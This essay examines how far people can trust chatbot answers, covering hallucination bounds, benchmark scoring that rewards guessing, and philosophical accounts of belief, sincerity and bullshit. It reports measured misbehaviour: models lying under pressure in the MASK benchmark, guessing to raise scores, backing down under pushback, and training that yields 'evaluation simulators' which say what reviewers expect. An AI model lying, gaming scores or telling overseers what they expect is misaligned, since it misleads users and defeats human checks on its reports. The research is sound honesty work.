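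A listener can still learn something unlikely from a chatbot, such as a stranger's birthday, even though any given date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. This is possible because a source that answers an open question has many ways to be wrong. If a chatbot gets 95% of birthdays right and spreads its errors evenly over the 364 wrong dates, it will hardly ever name 4 March for someone born on another day. Its ratio for "4 March" is then nearly 7,000, and the listener can be 95% confident in the answer.

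Now suppose that whenever this chatbot gets a birthday wrong, it outputs 1 January. Its overall accuracy is still 95%, but when it outputs 1 January, the date is right only about 5% of the time. Popular misconceptions can have the same effect by drawing many errors to one answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer need not be a random guess, since models can reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Someone who hears a well-known myth from a chatbot should therefore trust it less than the chatbot's overall accuracy suggests.

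High accuracy doesn't show that a source tracks the truth. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, considers a disease that 2% of patients have. A program that rarely detects it will nearly always be right, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill. At the extreme, a program that declares all of 1,000 patients healthy is right 980 times, but nobody learns anything from it. A program that is right about 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy makes 50 mistakes instead of 20, but it catches 19 of the 20 ill patients, and a patient it flags should raise their estimate of having the disease from 2% to about 28%.

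### Consistent liars

Engineers have a similar problem with noisy telephone lines. Their simplest model is the binary symmetric channel, which carries a "yes" or a "no" but flips it with some fixed probability, *e*. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, worked out how much information such a channel can carry. Its capacity, in bits per answer, is

1 − *H*(*e*), where *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

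*H*(*e*) is the entropy of the error rate, which measures how uncertain the listener is about whether the channel flipped a particular answer. She gains one bit from a perfectly dependable answer to a question on which she had no idea either way.

| Error rate | Capacity in bits | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.92 | 99 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 19 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 3 |
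| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 | about 0.05 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

A source's capacity to carry information falls faster than its accuracy. A source that is wrong 5% of the time can carry 29% less information than a perfect one, and a source that is wrong 25% of the time can carry about 80% less. A source that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss and carries no information.

Past that point the capacity rises again. A source that always inverts the truth carries as much information as a perfect one, because a listener who knows about the inversion can reverse each answer to get the right one. Bertha was in effect two inverting channels in a row, because her lies about animals exactly undid her mistakes.

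A listener can get the truth by inverting a consistent liar's answers only if she knows it is a consistent liar. If she takes it at face value, she will be wrong about everything it tells her. If she thinks it equally likely to be a perfect liar or a perfect truth-teller, she learns nothing from its answer to a single question, though she could find out which it is by asking it something she already knows. Inverting also works only when there are two possible answers. If a consistent liar gives a date for somebody's birthday, she can rule out that date, but 364 others remain.

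A consistent liar is therefore informative without tracking the truth. A chatbot's ordinary users read its answers and believe them, so they need answers that track the truth.

The same mathematics applies to declining to answer. A source that never errs but declines 29% of questions at random carries 0.71 bits per question, as much as one that answers everything and errs 5% of the time. For someone asking about her medicines, the source that sometimes declines is still better, because she knows which questions remain open and can take those to a pharmacist. The other source occasionally gives her a wrong answer, and she can't tell which one it is.

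### Why a model comes with no guarantee against error

An ideal source would answer nearly everything and come with a proof that it couldn't be wrong. The theorem that Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 shows why training a model on text doesn't produce one. In full, the link it draws between a model's errors in writing and its errors in judging is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

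|*V*| is the number of valid texts the model could produce and |*E*| the number of plausible but erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit its training text. The judging test consists half of valid texts from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. The threshold probability above which the judge accepts a text is 1/|*E*|.

The proof considers two ways the judge can go wrong, one of which is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model gives an accepted error a probability above 1/|*E*|. An accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the errors in writing as to those in judging.

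The judge may instead reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30% of the training text and 15% of the test. If the model fits its training text well, about 30% of what it writes will also be texts it gives low probabilities. Valid texts can account for little of that 30%, because there are only |*V*| of them and no low-probability text has a probability above 1/|*E*|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the judge's.

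The assumption of error-free training text favors the model, since Kalai and colleagues expect real text to make matters worse. The theorem also assumes that the set of plausible texts is finite. It assumes nothing about the model's design, not even that the model predicts the next word.

The result is informative only when δ is small, meaning that the model's writing falls above the judge's threshold about as often as its training text does. Kalai and colleagues argue that pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were large, training could still easily improve the model's fit to the training text by scaling the higher probabilities up or down.

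Their rule of thumb about birthdays that appear only once comes from a more specific bound they prove for a simplified setting, where each answer is random and independent of the others. With a billion training examples, the corrections to the rule other than δ come to about one percentage point. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. They also show that a calibrated model can come close to it, so a better proof couldn't tighten it much.

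A low bound doesn't mean few errors, though. Books and articles get many mentions, so few of their titles should appear only once, yet language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a neural network may be a worse place to store titles than a database. Some model designs can't represent the distinctions they need to make. An old-fashioned model that uses only the last two words can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If it is given that sentence and its counterpart about a man equally often, it must get at least half of the endings wrong.

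None of this makes errors inevitable for every chatbot. The silent machine never errs, and the theorem allows this because the machine's δ is very large. The training text is full of dates and names, and the machine never writes any. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pre-trained. A model that never errs must have stopped imitating its training text, at least on questions it can't answer.

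They describe such a model as poorly calibrated, which is confusing because calibration usually means something else. In the usual sense, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance. A chatbot that answers "I don't know" about an obscure birthday can be perfectly calibrated in this sense but poorly calibrated in the theorem's, because its training text gave dates. The two senses can also agree. On multiple-choice questions, the pre-trained version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave probabilities that closely matched its accuracy, and later training made the match worse.

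A chatbot can avoid errors by abstaining, but its developers have to add that behaviour to what it learned from text, and somebody has to check that it abstains when it should. Sometimes abstaining is the only acceptable answer. For example, no model can work out the content of a well-encrypted message, however much text it was trained on.

### How scoring rewards guessing

Most popular tests of language models reward guessing, because they give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues show in the 2026 paper how badly this can distort a comparison. They gave the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA to two OpenAI models from 2025, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but it was right only about a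 fifth of the time when it answered, while GPT-5-mini was right more than two fifths of the time. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

The remedy they propose is to charge for errors and announce the charge in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A model with a probability *c* of being right then scores, on average,

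*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points by answering. This is more than zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above that level of confidence. A threshold of 50% means that an error costs 1 point, 75% means 3 points and 90% means 9. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring is the case where *t* is zero.

Ideally the penalty for an error would match the harm it does. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone. But the harm depends on the question and on who is asking, and people would disagree about it. Stating an explicit threshold, such as "answer only if you are more than 90% sure", avoids that argument, because a model can then be strict when the threshold is high and guess when it is zero. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It is limited as a test because real users, like the woman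 on warfarin, hardly ever state a threshold.

The 2026 paper also tests whether announced penalties would encourage developers to reduce errors. Four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether their own two answers agreed and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy ranking would reject the method. When the question stated the scoring rule, a version of the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

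Without the method, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so the machine that always answers "I don't know" would have scored higher than they did.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes in passing that checking one answer against another can miss consistent systematic errors. If a chatbot had wrongly learned that ibuprofen is harmless because shops sell it without a prescription, it would probably give the same wrong answer both times.

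A calibrated source can still be uninformative. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong, and always reports 0% confidence, is perfectly calibrated. A program that gives every patient a 2% chance of having Vandenburgh's disease is also calibrated if 2% of them have it, but no patient learns anything from it. When a source already tracks the truth, calibration lets listeners sort its answers by confidence. Someone settling a bet might act on 70% confidence, while someone choosing a painkiller might insist on 99%.

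### Could the belief easily have been false?

A likelihood ratio summarises a source's performance over many claims. Many philosophers think that knowledge also depends on whether the particular belief could easily have been false. They call a belief safe if it is true in all nearby possible worlds (situations that differ only slightly from the actual one) where the person forms it in the same way. Vandenburgh illustrates this with a clock that stopped at 8:14. A person who happens to glance at it at 8:14 gets a true belief, but the same glance a minute later would have given them a false one.

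In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) uses a lottery to argue that a high probability of being right is not enough for knowledge. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but Pritchard says they don't know it, because they would be wrong if a few balls had fallen differently. They can come to know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. He asks readers who doubt this to imagine a friend tearing up their ticket just because of the odds, which would appall most people. Yet a newspaper could well misprint a number more often than once in several million results, so probability alone doesn't explain the difference.

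Safety needs careful definition, or the yes-machine will pass. Horvath (2008), in *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, considers the belief that there is carbon on Earth. Since human beings are partly made of carbon, nobody could easily hold that belief while it was false, however silly their reason for it. If someone believes it because the yes-machine printed "yes", the belief meets the simple definition. Horvath therefore adds a second principle, that any *other* belief the person might easily have formed in the same way must be true as well. The yes-machine fails this, because it would have endorsed the claim that there is no carbon on Earth just as readily. (The second principle also deals with lucky guesses in mathematics, where a true answer could not have been false.)

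With both principles, safety requires something close to tracking, and it sets no condition on the source's state of mind. Horvath's example is Peter, who never tells people anything false. A unique cosmic event makes him blurt out to Thomas that sound waves with frequencies between 20 Hz and 20 kHz occur. Peter has no evidence for this, but speaking produces such waves, so saying it makes it true. Thomas believes him and couldn't easily have been wrong. Horvath concludes that Thomas knows, but admits that someone who finds this absurd could blame the safety account instead. The example is too strange to settle much, but it shows that a defender of safety must accept that a hearer can learn a fact from a speaker who never learned it, if the tie between statement and fact is strong enough.

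Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, doubts that safety is worth wanting. He argues that people have no recognisable interest in their beliefs being safely true. They want to be safe from error themselves, able to get the right answer to a question that matters to them, whatever that answer is. This fits the woman on warfarin, who wants a source that would have warned her if the drugs were dangerous together and reassured her if they weren't. A likelihood ratio directly measures how well a source does this.

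#### Are chatbot answers safe?

Pritchard thinks generative AI is reliable but unsafe. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, comes close to failing on every jump. He argues that we can't gain knowledge simply by trusting generative AI, just as we shouldn't trust that parachute. As evidence, he cites chatbots' habit of inventing facts and sources, then taking them back as soon as a user objects. He thinks this shows they are indifferent to truth, so even when an answer is right, it could easily have been false. He allows that people can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they check its answers independently.

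The comparison with the parachute assumes what needs to be shown. The fact that a chatbot invents birthdays doesn't mean it could easily get the capital of France wrong. According to Kalai and colleagues, models rarely get capitals wrong because their training text repeats them so often. The warning about warfarin and ibuprofen is also common. If a chatbot would have given the same warning however the woman had phrased her question, her belief could not easily have been false. The quick retractions are weak evidence too, because reviewers tend to favor agreement, and training could therefore make a model back down under pressure whether or not its first answer was sound.

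Nikolaj Pedersen reached a conclusion similar to Pritchard's from a different argument. In a talk at the UC Irvine conference, he argued that many true beliefs based on AI aren't knowledge because they violate safety. He drew on research into adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a system fail. Changes to an image that no person would notice can make a program misclassify it, and Vandenburgh cites a method that does this by changing a single pixel. If such a small change would have produced a false output, it seems the true output could easily have been false.

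But a small change to an image isn't always a small change to the world. Vandenburgh argues that we should judge a system by how likely an attack is where people actually use it. People can be tricked too. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an honest zoo still know they are looking at zebras. By this standard, Pedersen's evidence counts much more against an image classifier that faces determined attackers than against one that nobody is trying to fool.

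Chatbots differ from image classifiers in a way that could help Pedersen's case, because people often reword a question but nobody alters a pixel by accident. If "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" got a warning and "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?" did not, the first answer would be unsafe even with no attacker involved. So the most useful test of a chatbot's safety is to reword the question in ordinary ways and check that the answer still holds.

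### Choosing the range of questions

Safety also depends on where a person uses a system. Vandenburgh imagines a program that detects Covid well but mistakes SARS, a related disease, for it. In a hospital that hardly ever sees SARS, its Covid diagnoses can be reliable and safe. If the hospital starts to see many SARS patients, even the correct diagnoses become unsafe, though the program hasn't changed, because each correctly diagnosed patient could easily have had SARS and got the same result.

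He also describes a real detector, whose developers took X-rays of Covid patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another. The program partly learned to tell the collections apart, using clues such as the space above the patient's shoulders. It did very well on images from those collections and worse on images from elsewhere. Quoting its accuracy without naming the collections would have misled the hospital.

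The same difficulty arises for any claim that a chatbot is reliable, because somebody has to choose the questions over which to count its errors. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Horvath shows that the choice can't be too broad. If the woman's way of forming her belief is "being told", it is unsafe, because there are many bad informants. Even eyesight would be unsafe if the method were "looking at things" in any light and at any distance. The choice can't be too narrow either. If the method is "believing this chatbot's answer to this question, in these words, today", any source that happens to be right has a perfect record.

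The choice can change the verdict. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about 1,000 pairs of drugs. It is right about 99% of the 900 common pairs and 60% of the 100 rare ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, which describes neither group. If it errs equally often in both directions, its likelihood ratio is 99 for the common pairs but only 1.5 for the rare ones, so someone asking about a rare pair learns very little from its answer despite the high overall accuracy.

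A reasonable range would include questions on the same kind of subject that the training text covers about equally well, in the various wordings people use. Testers should fix the range before looking at the answers, since otherwise they could choose one that includes mostly correct answers. Even with these rules, two honest testers could disagree about whether to group warfarin with all prescription drugs or only with the drugs people ask about most.

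The listener also may not know which group her question falls into. Warfarin and ibuprofen are a common pair, so the 99% figure applies to the answer she got. But if she knows only the chatbot's overall record with drug pairs, she has no grounds for being more than about 95% confident in that answer.

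## Sincerity and honesty in a system that may have no beliefs

Many people would rather get an answer about drugs from a pharmacist than from a chatbot, even if both had the same record of accuracy. One reason they might give is that the pharmacist means it. Before asking whether that matters, it helps to separate some ideas that people often lump together as "honesty".

### Sincere, honest, truthful

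The philosopher Bernard Williams held that telling people the truth takes two virtues, accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy is taking care to get one's beliefs right, and sincerity is saying what one actually believes. For chatbots, "accuracy" usually means the share of statements that are true, whether or not anyone took care over them.

A statement is sincere if the speaker believes it. Honesty is the settled disposition to speak sincerely and not to deceive, including with true statements. A source is truthful if what it states is true, whatever it believes. Evans and colleagues applied this distinction between truthfulness and honesty to AI in 2021. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of lying, on which a liar states something he believes to be false and intends the listener to accept it as true.

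Sincerity and truth can therefore combine in four ways:

| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | A pharmacist believes that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, and says so. | A pharmacist has read a misprinted leaflet, believes the two are safe together, and says so. |
| Insincere | A salesman wrongly believes the two are safe together, but calls them dangerous to sell his own painkiller. | A shopkeeper knows the two are dangerous together, but calls them safe to make a sale. |

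The salesman has lied, on the definition above, and told his customer the truth by accident.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty mathematically. An answer is honest if it is the one the speaker thinks most probable. They show that an honest answer can be false with the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside and he believes them, his call is honest but false, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks somebody has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but false, though the error comes from his own mistaken belief about the linesmen.

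Under this definition, a guess can count as honest. If a chatbot gave 4 March a slightly higher probability than any other date, it could flatly state that a stranger was born on 4 March and count as honest, though it would almost certainly be wrong. Most people would call that answer misleading unless it came with a warning. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that someone can also ask how confident the speaker is, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

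### Do chatbots believe anything?

A thermometer isn't in the table because it has no belief for its reading to match or contradict. Whether a chatbot belongs in the table depends on whether it has beliefs.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think ChatGPT has beliefs. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, able to know, believe, want and wonder. On their view, ChatGPT means what it says. Their main premise is that people make sense of chatbots by attributing a whole network of attitudes to them. Suppose the woman on warfarin mentions a past stomach ulcer and the chatbot's warning becomes stronger. The natural explanation is that it knows ulcers can bleed. Cappelen and Dever think philosophers resist such explanations because they built their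 theories of mind and language around human beings.

A natural explanation can still be false, as when people say that a lift has forgotten them. At the UC Irvine conference, Yunlong Cao argued that experts can in principle verify any computer algorithm by inspecting its steps, so the algorithm itself best explains the output and nobody needs a mental explanation. But this argument may prove too much, since a person would presumably still have beliefs even if someone could inspect every step in their brain. A list of billions of multiplications would also do little to help anyone understand why the warning became stronger.

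One quick argument that language models have beliefs is that they know the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) rejects this as too simple, because carrying information isn't enough for belief. An atlas carries the same information about France. Even a state that represents the world needn't be a belief, because a belief must also be defective if it is false. A state that represented what people usually write about warfarin would work properly if it matched their writing, including the myths. Anyone who claims that chatbots have beliefs therefore needs to show that some of a model's internal states are defective when false. Training that rewards correct answers in mathematics is a promising place to look for such states, but most of what a model learns comes from imitating text.

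Whether a system has beliefs also depends on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a wide range of theories would grant beliefs to language agents, which are programs built around a language model that keep their plans and memories as ordinary sentences. According to one theory, believing something means having a representation of it that affects behaviour in the right way, perhaps as a sentence in an inner language of thought. Language agents easily meet this condition because "their language of thought is English!" Functionalists define belief by the role it plays in a larger system. Language agents also qualify if common sense describes that role, but they may not if it is whatever psychologists discover in human beings, because agents are built so differently. Other theories tie belief to action, and *AI Deception* (2023) argues that these can cover language models too,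 since answering questions is a complex kind of behaviour. A plain chatbot that answers one question about ibuprofen has a weaker claim to belief than an agent that stores a plan and carries it out.

In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly defends the opposite view from how the chatbots of 2023 worked. Engineers can explain how such a program predicts text without mentioning beliefs, so Connolly thinks that, at this level of description, we have no more reason to attribute beliefs to a chatbot than to an equation. Baggio's diagnostic program, HealthBot-X, was also a source without beliefs. The best objection is that a description of neurons wouldn't mention beliefs either. Connolly concedes that the argument may beg the question against some theories that treat the mind as a kind of computation.

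*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, argues that a simple question-answering system does not, properly speaking, have beliefs, because it doesn't inhabit the world that human speakers share. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the word "belief" fits best when someone engages with the world, finds something out, and adjusts what they do and say. He adds that the word gradually requires less caution as developers give these systems more capabilities. A chatbot that looks up ibuprofen, finds that its draft answer was wrong and changes it comes closer to fitting this description than a model that only continues text.

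Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take the middle position, quoted in *Chatbot apologies* (2025), that the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Tori Cotton, at the UC Irvine conference, similarly described chatbots as trained to take on belief-like informational states without being conscious agents. This makes sense if belief has several features that can occur without one another, such as guiding what one says on related topics and changing in response to evidence.

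On the middle position, a chatbot's "somewhat belief-like" states might lack the stability that sincerity needs. A sincere speaker must have a reasonably stable view for her words to match. If a chatbot's internal state about warfarin changed whenever someone reworded the question, a sincere answer would have nothing to express. Insincerity needs a view too, so a program that couldn't believe or disbelieve anything couldn't lie either. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) notes that people can assert what they don't believe, but finds it plausible that they must at least be able to believe or disbelieve it.

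If a stable enough state guides a chatbot's answers on a subject, it may not matter whether we call that state a belief. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* allows that the question might be theoretically irrelevant. A listener can still ask whether a particular answer matches the state that guides the others. Statements that a chatbot makes about itself are harder to accept as sincere. *Chatbot apologies* argues that a chatbot uses "I" only because its training text was full of first-person language, and that echoing such language doesn't give it beliefs about itself. So a chatbot's statement that "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding" is more plausibly sincere than its "I'm sorry I got that wrong".

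### Is chatbot text bullshit?

In 1986 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published *On Bullshit*, an essay about speech made without caring what the truth is. He distinguishes this from lying, because a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?* (Gorrieri, 2024) retells the anecdote Frankfurt uses to introduce the idea. Fania Pascal, in hospital after having her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she didn't know what such a dog feels like. Frankfurt takes Wittgenstein's complaint to be that she wasn't even trying to be accurate.

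Several philosophers have argued that chatbot text is bullshit in this technical sense, even when it is true. The best-known argument, from 2024, covers two cases. If a chatbot has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they presumably match its makers' design goal of producing convincing, human-like text. In both cases the chatbot is indifferent to whether its sentences are true. They may well be true more often than chance, because the chatbot imitates human writing and people often write true things, but a human bullshitter may also be right more often than chance.

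Defenders of this argument distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about one's aims. They are confident that chatbots produce soft bullshit, and more tentatively suggest that chatbots also produce hard bullshit, because their design makes them seem like speakers with beliefs and aims.

Under Gorrieri's stricter test, a bullshitter must disregard whether statements are true, must not admit to this, and must have an ulterior motive. Gorrieri argues that ChatGPT meets all three conditions because its developers built it to sound plausible, it presents every answer confidently, and it serves OpenAI's interest in keeping users in the chat.

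Parts of this case are out of date. GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions in the SimpleQA test, so not every chatbot answers everything with confidence. The claim that developers aim only at plausible text fits pre-training much better than post-training, which rewards correct answers where reviewers or programs can check them. If a chatbot can have aims, it could aim to be right about arithmetic, but it is much less likely to aim to be right about the birthdays of obscure people.

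Other critics object that indifference is an attitude, so a system with no mind can't be indifferent. Defenders of the bullshit view can reply that they mean only a lack of concern for the truth, but every thermometer lacks that concern too. Another proposal is to judge the system by its procedure instead of its attitudes, and to call its answer to a factual question bullshit only if nothing first checked whether the answer was true. By that standard, a chatbot that checked its drafts against a good drug database would stop bullshitting about drugs, even though part of it still only predicts words.

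#### Learning from a source that doesn't care

Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, considers whether people can learn from chatbot text if it is bullshit. He argues that they can learn more directly from a lie. He imagines a friend who wants people to think he is an insomniac and always understates how much he slept. When this friend claims three hours, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept for longer. If the friend is bullshitting instead, and has no idea how long he slept, nobody can infer anything from his claim. According to Landes, this is because a lie, unlike bullshit, has by definition some connection to the truth.

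Landes allows that bullshit can still prompt people to find things out. For example, someone bored in front of Monet's *Haystacks* remarks, just to sound clever, that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. A companion studies the painting and sees that this is right. Landes concludes that people should use chatbots only for things within their "epistemic reach", meaning things they could find out for themselves. They can run code to see if it works, and judge a moral argument by their own reasoning.

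On this view, the woman on warfarin shouldn't rely on the chatbot's warning, because she can't test the combination herself. But the insomniac example changes two things at once, because the bullshitting friend neither cares about the truth nor knows how long he slept. Suppose he still doesn't care, but wears a watch that measures his sleep well, and reads out its number because that is easier than inventing one. His listeners can now learn how long he slept. So they couldn't learn it before because what he said had no connection to the facts, and his indifference alone wouldn't have stopped them.

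A chatbot can therefore be indifferent to the truth and still give answers that track it, with a high likelihood ratio. Whether a real chatbot's answers do so has to be tested, and calling them "bullshit" doesn't settle the question.

The bullshit view does suggest where to look for errors. A source trained to produce plausible text should do badly where the plausible answer is false, as with popular myths. Indifference is also risky when something breaks. If the watch stopped, a friend who cared about the truth might notice that he had apparently slept for three hours every night that week, while an indifferent friend would keep reading out the number.

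### Contradictions under pressure

A test of sincerity has to compare what a source states with what it believes. Many supposed tests of chatbot honesty measure only whether the answers are true, so a model that learns more facts appears to become more honest. With the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI try to separate honesty from accuracy. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives when nobody is pressing it to say something false, provided that it answers related questions consistently. They don't settle whether models believe things in the human sense.

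MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. The researchers hold back the rest to check whether developers have tuned a model to the public ones. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The researchers give the model a realistic task that creates an incentive to state something false, such as writing a press statement or finishing a draft that already contains a falsehood. Some examples give the model private facts and instructions that encourage it to give the user a false account.

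The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers disagree, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model extracts the claims from each response, and a program compares them. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer. Evasions don't count as lies, nor do answers on matters where the model has no recorded belief. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

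These are the results for five of the models, as percentages of the examples:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 25.7 | 71.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 23.0 |

Every model was honest in fewer than half of the examples. Testing each task only once understates how many tasks can lead a model to lie. When the researchers repeated each pressured task ten times and counted a lie in any attempt, the share of tasks with a lie rose to 42.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 63.0% for GPT-4o.

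Ren and colleagues then compared 27 models by how much computation was used to train them. They used Spearman's coefficient, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. The coefficient was 87.3% for computation and correct beliefs and −59.9% for computation and honesty, so models trained with more computation generally scored higher on correct beliefs but lower on honesty.

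The negative correlation is hard to interpret because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model can score well by having no consistent belief to contradict. This is mostly why Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scores 86.9%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. When the researchers left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation weakened, and on the ten-attempt measure it disappeared. The results therefore don't firmly show that larger models are less honest, but they do show that knowing more facts didn't make models more honest.

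MASK detects a contradiction between two answers. The definition of lying also includes an intention to deceive, but the researchers built that intention into the scenarios and didn't check whether the models had it. Someone who shares Connolly's view could therefore accept every number in the table and deny that any model lied. A person who drafts a misleading press release on request, for example, might regard it as the client's statement. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous answer had been a lie, its reply agreed with their label in 83.6% of cases. This suggests that the model can recognise the contradiction, but not that it meant to deceive anyone. They also found that larger models more often answer related questions consistently, which helps the case for belief-like states.

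The lie rates aren't estimates of how often a chatbot would mislead the woman on warfarin. She asks a neutral question, much like the ones the researchers use to find out what the model believes. But she can't see any instructions a company may have given the chatbot, so she can't be sure that it is answering without pressure. The models also date from February 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the table doesn't show how often today's chatbots contradict themselves.

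#### Making models more honest

Honesty scores varied widely between models with similar levels of knowledge, so the differences probably come from how developers design and fine-tune them. Ren and colleagues also asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models with a stronger preference for the honest outcomes lied less on MASK.

Telling a model to be honest helps a little. An instruction to respond in an "honest and truthful" way raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 percentage points and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 8.8 points.

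Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, recorded a model's internal activity on pairs of prompts designed to bring out honest and dishonest behaviour, and found the direction in which the activity typically differed. They then shifted the activity in the honest direction while the model was answering. A model processes text in a series of layers, and earlier methods often shifted the activity at only one of them. Góral and colleagues spread the shift over many layers and made it strongest in the middle.

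In tests on seven fairly small models whose internals are public, spreading the push across layers produced higher MASK honesty in six of them than either no push or a push at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.8% to 38.0% with the spread-out push. Pushing at a single layer sometimes lowered honesty, as in Qwen-2.5-7B, which fell from 27.0% to 24.4% with the single-layer push but rose to 33.9% with the spread-out one. The exception was a Mistral model, which rose from 18.9% to 32.9% with the spread-out push but to 40.7% with the single-layer one.

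These gains require no retraining, but they leave the models honest in well under half of the examples. It is also unclear whether the push makes a model report its belief-like states or only makes it act like someone who has just been told to be honest.

### Can anyone check sincerity from outside?

MASK can detect when a model contradicts itself, but it can't show that the model's neutral answer was sincere, because a model that consistently gave the answer its testers expected would never contradict itself. This limitation matters most when the testers don't know the answer, which is also when people would most like an honest expert.

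In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means training a capable AI system to honestly report what it knows, including on matters its questioners can't observe. Friedl and colleagues restate the problem mathematically and prove limits on what training by feedback can guarantee.

Suppose reviewers grade a model's answers about which pairs of drugs are safe to take together. They know all the common pairs but wrongly think that one rare pair is safe. If training covers only common pairs, the reviewers never make a mistake. One model might learn to report its own best guess and another to report whatever the reviewers would say, and both would get full marks because they give the same answer to every graded question. But if both models have worked out that the rare pair is dangerous, the first will warn a patient who asks about it, while the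 second will tell her it is safe.

Friedl and colleagues call the second model an evaluation simulator. Their main theorem applies to training that rewards a model according to the evaluators' judgement and doesn't otherwise favour one model over another that would do equally well. If the evaluators are always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, such training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, because both would get the same feedback.

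Evaluators who make mistakes during training create a worse problem. If a model can learn to predict the mistakes, it loses marks for honest answers whenever it has better information than the evaluators. Friedl and colleagues prove that every sufficiently capable model will then be an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm because a model can't predict them. Reviewers' well-documented preference for answers that agree with them looks more like a mistake a model could learn to predict.

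Another of their theorems, a more encouraging one, shows that if a model has enough information to work out the truth and is capable enough to use it, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Evaluators who can see the truth can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. The referee who trusts his linesmen would do best to call what he believes if an infallible video review checked every decision afterwards. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has no such review, so the chatbot's honesty has to carry over to cases where nobody checks the answer.

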